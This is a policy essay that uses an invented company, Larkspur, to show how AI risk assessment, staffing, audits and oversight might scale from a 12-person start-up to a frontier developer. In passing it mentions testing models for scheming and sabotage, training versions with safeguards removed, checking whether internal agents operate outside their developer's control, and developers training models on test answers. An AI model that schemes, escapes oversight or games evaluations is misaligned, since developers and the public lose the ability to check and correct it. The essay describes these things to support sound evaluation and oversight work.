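Larkspur, an invented company, starts with a homework helper for schools, turns it into a popular chatbot, trains its own model and eventually becomes a large frontier developer. All its figures are illustrative. The shares of staff time are rough guesses, because no accepted standard exists. They cover testing, monitoring and reviews, but not building safeguards.

| | 12 people | 80 people | 400 people | 3,000 people |
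|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Adapts an open-weight model for schools | Consumer chatbot whose users double every two months | Own near-frontier model, $300m in revenue | Large frontier developer, $4bn in revenue |
| Owner of the assessment | One founder | Full-time head of safety | Risk officer who doesn't run research or products | Risk officer, with a board committee above |
| Main indicators | Harmful requests answered, compared with the original model | The same, plus replies to testers posing as teenagers, and the backlog of user reports | The same, plus hacking and biology scores, and filter failures | The same, plus what internal agents can reach and how long they run unchecked |
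| Routine checks | Every version | Every version and every week | Every version and at least every month | Every version, with continuous monitoring of agents |
| Triggers for a fuller review | New base model, tool or kind of user | The same, plus each doubling of users | The same, plus fourfold effective compute, six months, or a score near the danger level | The same, plus wider access for internal agents |
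| Written record | Two pages for each release | Risk register and incident log | Safety framework and a full report on each model | Published framework, and summaries of internal risks every three months |
| Outside check | A specialist for two days a year | Child-safety testers each time users quadruple | Limited audit (AAL-1) and specialist testers | Yearly audit and embedded evaluators |
| Share of staff time | 2% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

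### Twelve people

Larkspur downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on homework questions. The main danger is that fine-tuning weakens the model's original safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that some companies that modify models could have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, but they note that the EU's AI Office expects its rules for general-purpose models to cover very few such companies. Larkspur is also far below the compute thresholds in the three US state laws, so most of what follows is voluntary.

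A cheap test is to send the same 300 harmful requests to the original model and to Larkspur's version. If the original answers 15 and Larkspur's answers 60, Larkspur's training has probably damaged the safeguards, and Larkspur should repair them or add a filter before release. If Larkspur tested only its own version, it would not know whether the original model also answered about 60.

Larkspur can rely on the original developer's tests for biological weapons if they were thorough and covered the model without its safeguards. A criminal can already download that model, so Larkspur's version adds little risk unless further training has given it new capabilities. Larkspur should therefore run a short benchmark for severe capabilities on its own version and check its training data. Training on homework questions is unlikely to cause a problem, but METR's template for smaller developers requires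 heavier measures for any model specially trained on chemical or biological data.

One founder decides whether to release each version, and somebody else confirms that the tests were run, following Campos and colleagues' advice to separate the two jobs. The written record lists the base model, the changes, the test results and who approved the release. If Larkspur releases a version every month and spends two days checking each one, the checks take 24 days a year. Half a day of monitoring each week takes about as long, and the yearly outside visit might take another five days. The total is about 53 of the team's 2,640 working days, or 2%.

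### Eighty people

Larkspur still uses somebody else's model, but it now sells directly to the public. If it starts the year with 200,000 users and that number doubles every two months, it will have 12.8 million by the end. Reassessing at every doubling therefore means six assessments a year, most of them light.

The number of people who read user reports has to grow too. Suppose one user in 10,000 makes a serious complaint each month and each complaint takes half an hour to investigate. Two people can handle 640 complaints a month, which is enough until Larkspur has 6.4 million users, ten months into the year. If it takes four months to hire and train a third person, Larkspur should start looking in month six, when two people still seem like plenty. The age of the oldest unread complaint is a useful indicator of whether the team is falling behind.

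Many of the new users are children, so the most important tests concern vulnerable people. Thinking Machines hired an outside company, Handshake AI, to test how its models handled suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. Larkspur could commission similar tests each time its number of users quadruples, which happens every four months at its current pace. Character.AI's history is a good reason to commission them before a law requires it.

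The five safety staff are a head of safety, two people who read complaints, a tester and an engineer. They make up about 6% of all staff, the largest share at any of the four sizes. Larkspur's reach is growing much faster than its workforce, and it has no older safety team to build on.

### Four hundred people

Larkspur has now trained its own model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold, so the company must do a full risk assessment under EU law, but it is below the American threshold, so the company has no obligations under the three state laws. Larkspur also needs a safety framework, a risk officer who can challenge the people running research, and outside evaluators.

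Thinking Machines is a real company with models at roughly this level. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before their release:

- Its own staff tested for help with weapons and hacking, and for other misuse, including when the models had tools. They also tried harmful requests alongside harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages.
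- Four outside organisations tested the models. FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking, for example, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
- Researchers trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do once somebody had removed their safeguards.

These are sensible tests, and Larkspur could copy most of them. Testing versions without safeguards would be useful even if Larkspur keeps its weights private, because it would show what a thief could do with a stolen copy. But Thinking Machines mainly asked whether its models added to the risk from existing open models, and concluded that they probably did not. The next lab can then compare its model with Inkling. Stelling and colleagues criticise several larger developers for similar comparisons, because standards can slip a little with each release, so Larkspur should also compare its model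 with a fixed danger level.

Before it trains a much larger model, a developer should assess how dangerous that model could be. Under METR's template, it estimates this from earlier results, then writes a case for why the planned training is safe, which an outside organisation has to approve. The developer repeats its full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough, it halts development until it can.

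Suppose Larkspur's next run will use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, five times as much compute as its last one. The company will become a frontier developer under the state laws as soon as training begins. If its revenue is doubling every year, its run rate will pass $500 million in about nine months. It will then have to publish a framework as a large developer, so it should write that framework now, while it can still change the plans for the new model.

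Two full assessments a year, at 160 person-days each, would take about one and a half full-time people. Another 18 or so might run the routine tests, check flagged conversations and work with the outside reviewers, bringing the total to about 5% of staff. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the limited audit would cost 0.1% to 0.2% of revenue, which Larkspur can afford.

### A large frontier developer

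Larkspur now has 3,000 people and $4 billion in revenue, so the state laws' heavier duties apply to it and much of this work is required. The main new danger comes from inside the company, where thousands of AI agents may be writing code and running experiments.

Embedded evaluators can examine those agents before a model goes on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early outside assessment of internal agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which examined the risk of agents operating outside their developer's control. The assessment covered one month, and Larkspur's agents could gain new powers in less time. Larkspur would therefore need its own continuous checks on which computers the agents can reach, and a new review before giving them wider access.

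The board also needs real power. OpenAI's framework lets its board reverse management's decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight. But the company's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Larkspur should settle who has that authority long before anyone disagrees about a particular launch.

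When Larkspur has 3,000 employees, its assessment team might have 120 people, or 4% of the staff. The share can fall as the company grows because a full assessment of one model takes about as much work at a company of 3,000 as at one of 400. The share should rise again if Larkspur starts releasing models more often or gives its agents much more freedom.

### What should not shrink with size

A small company can have fewer committees, shorter reports and less frequent outside visits. It should still test for severe capabilities, as small developers covered by the EU's Code must. A company that adapts another developer's model can often do this in a few days by reading the original tests and checking what its changes added. A company that trains a new model has no original tests to rely on, so it needs to do more.

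To prepare for incident reporting, the 12-person Larkspur needs only a page with the right phone numbers and the name of the person who will call them. If a school says the company's homework helper encouraged a pupil to self-harm, Larkspur should tell the other schools and the supplier of the base model, since other companies' products may have the same fault. It could adopt the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines that New York and Illinois set for frontier developers.

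Finally, somebody must be able to stop a release. In a start-up this will usually be a founder, who may also be the person most eager to launch. The company could let a colleague delay a launch for a week, and require a founder who overrules that colleague to send written reasons to the board or the main investor. This wouldn't stop a determined founder, but it would make a careless decision harder to hide.

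Staff also need a way to raise concerns. METR's template lets them report anonymously, but anonymity is hard to keep among 12 people. An outside adviser whom anyone can call would probably be more useful.

### A tiny lab with a very capable model

A company of 15 people could raise $1 billion and train a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. It would have about as many employees as Larkspur did at its smallest, but its model would be as dangerous as a large developer's. It would need the full tests that Larkspur ran at 400 people and the controls on internal agents that Larkspur had at 3,000.

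Two full assessments a year would take 320 person-days, or about 10% of the lab's working time. That is a lot of work but feasible, and the lab can pay outsiders to do much of it. A $600,000 audit would cost 0.06% of the money the lab has raised. A shortage of staff is a poor excuse here, because the lab chose to spend its money on something else.

Security may be the harder problem. For models that can automate AI research, METR's template requires protection even against top-priority operations by state hackers. A developer with fifteen staff is unlikely to manage that alone. If it can't buy the protection or move the model to a company that has it, it should stop developing the model.

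A lab with $2 million in revenue would have the same duties and no way to pay for them. It could limit the danger by keeping the weights private and letting a few vetted users try the model under supervision. Thinking Machines recommends widening access in stages this way, with each step depending on evidence from the last. But the lab will take these precautions only if it has run the light test and believed the result. No compute or revenue threshold would cover such a lab, and I don't see a good solution.

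Such labs may remain rare for a while. FutureSearch forecasts Safe Superintelligence's first frontier model for April 2031, but the range runs from November 2027 to July 2039, so a regulator would be unwise to plan around the middle date.

### A huge company with a low-risk product

The opposite case is an electronics company with 100,000 staff and a small model that sorts photographs on a billion phones. The model can't write malware or answer questions about weapons. If categories were based on employees or revenue, the company would fall into the one with the heaviest requirements and have to pay for tests of abilities the model plainly lacks.

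A developer with a billion users should run the light tests once for each new model and spend the rest of its assessment effort on risks that come from its reach. A privacy fault that affects one user in ten million would affect 100 people, so the developer needs good monitoring and a quick way to issue a correction. Ten people might be enough for this, and it would be fine that they made up only 0.01% of a staff of 100,000.

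Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft similarly screens for highly capable models and gives them extra scrutiny, while less capable ones stay under its general rules for AI. This saves a lot of needless work, provided the screening covers every model the company uses, not only those it sells.

The light treatment should end when the product changes. If the company adds a feature that edits photographs, people might use it to make sexual images of classmates, as X's users did with Grok. The company should do a fuller assessment before launching the feature, even if its size and number of users haven't changed.

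### How small companies can share the cost

The supplier of a base model is in the best position to help, because one test can serve everyone who adapts the model. Suppose 200 companies build on the same model and each would spend $100,000 on a light test, for a total of $20 million. If the supplier ran the test once for $100,000 and published the questions it could safely share, each company might spend $5,000 checking the effects of its own changes, and the total would fall to $1.1 million.

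This works only if the supplier is honest and thorough, and suppliers have an incentive to present their models as safe. The adapting company also can't easily check. Williams and colleagues warn that it may know too little about the original model to identify the risks it has added. A useful test kit would therefore include the model's scores with safeguards removed and a list of changes that would make the results unreliable.

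A supplier can also keep the model on its own computers and let customers fine-tune it there, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. The supplier can then watch for misuse, keep some safeguards in place and withdraw access, none of which it can do once a customer has downloaded the model. The small company gets help with monitoring, but it comes to depend on the supplier and may have to trust it with sensitive data.

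Small companies don't have to write their frameworks from scratch. METR (2025) has released a template, based mainly on the EU's Code, that anyone can copy without permission. It includes a section on models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. METR also has a template for smaller developers, which sometimes lets a company rely on tests of another model, as G42 does.

Expert evaluators have mostly given free help to companies that could pay for it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its pilot risk assessments. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts, since these companies have some of the most capable models, but it does little to help a team of 12.

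Government evaluators could fill the gap. The EU's AI Office may already help small companies find outside evaluators under the Code. If a light test took one evaluator five working days, a public team of ten could test 440 models a year. Companies whose models did badly would move to the front of the queue for a full assessment, and the government could pay for it if they couldn't afford it.

A gap in a common test affects every developer that uses it. If 400 companies use the same hacking test and it misses a new kind of attack, all 400 may think they are safe. Developers could also train their models on the answers. The public team should keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and spend part of each visit trying things the test doesn't cover.
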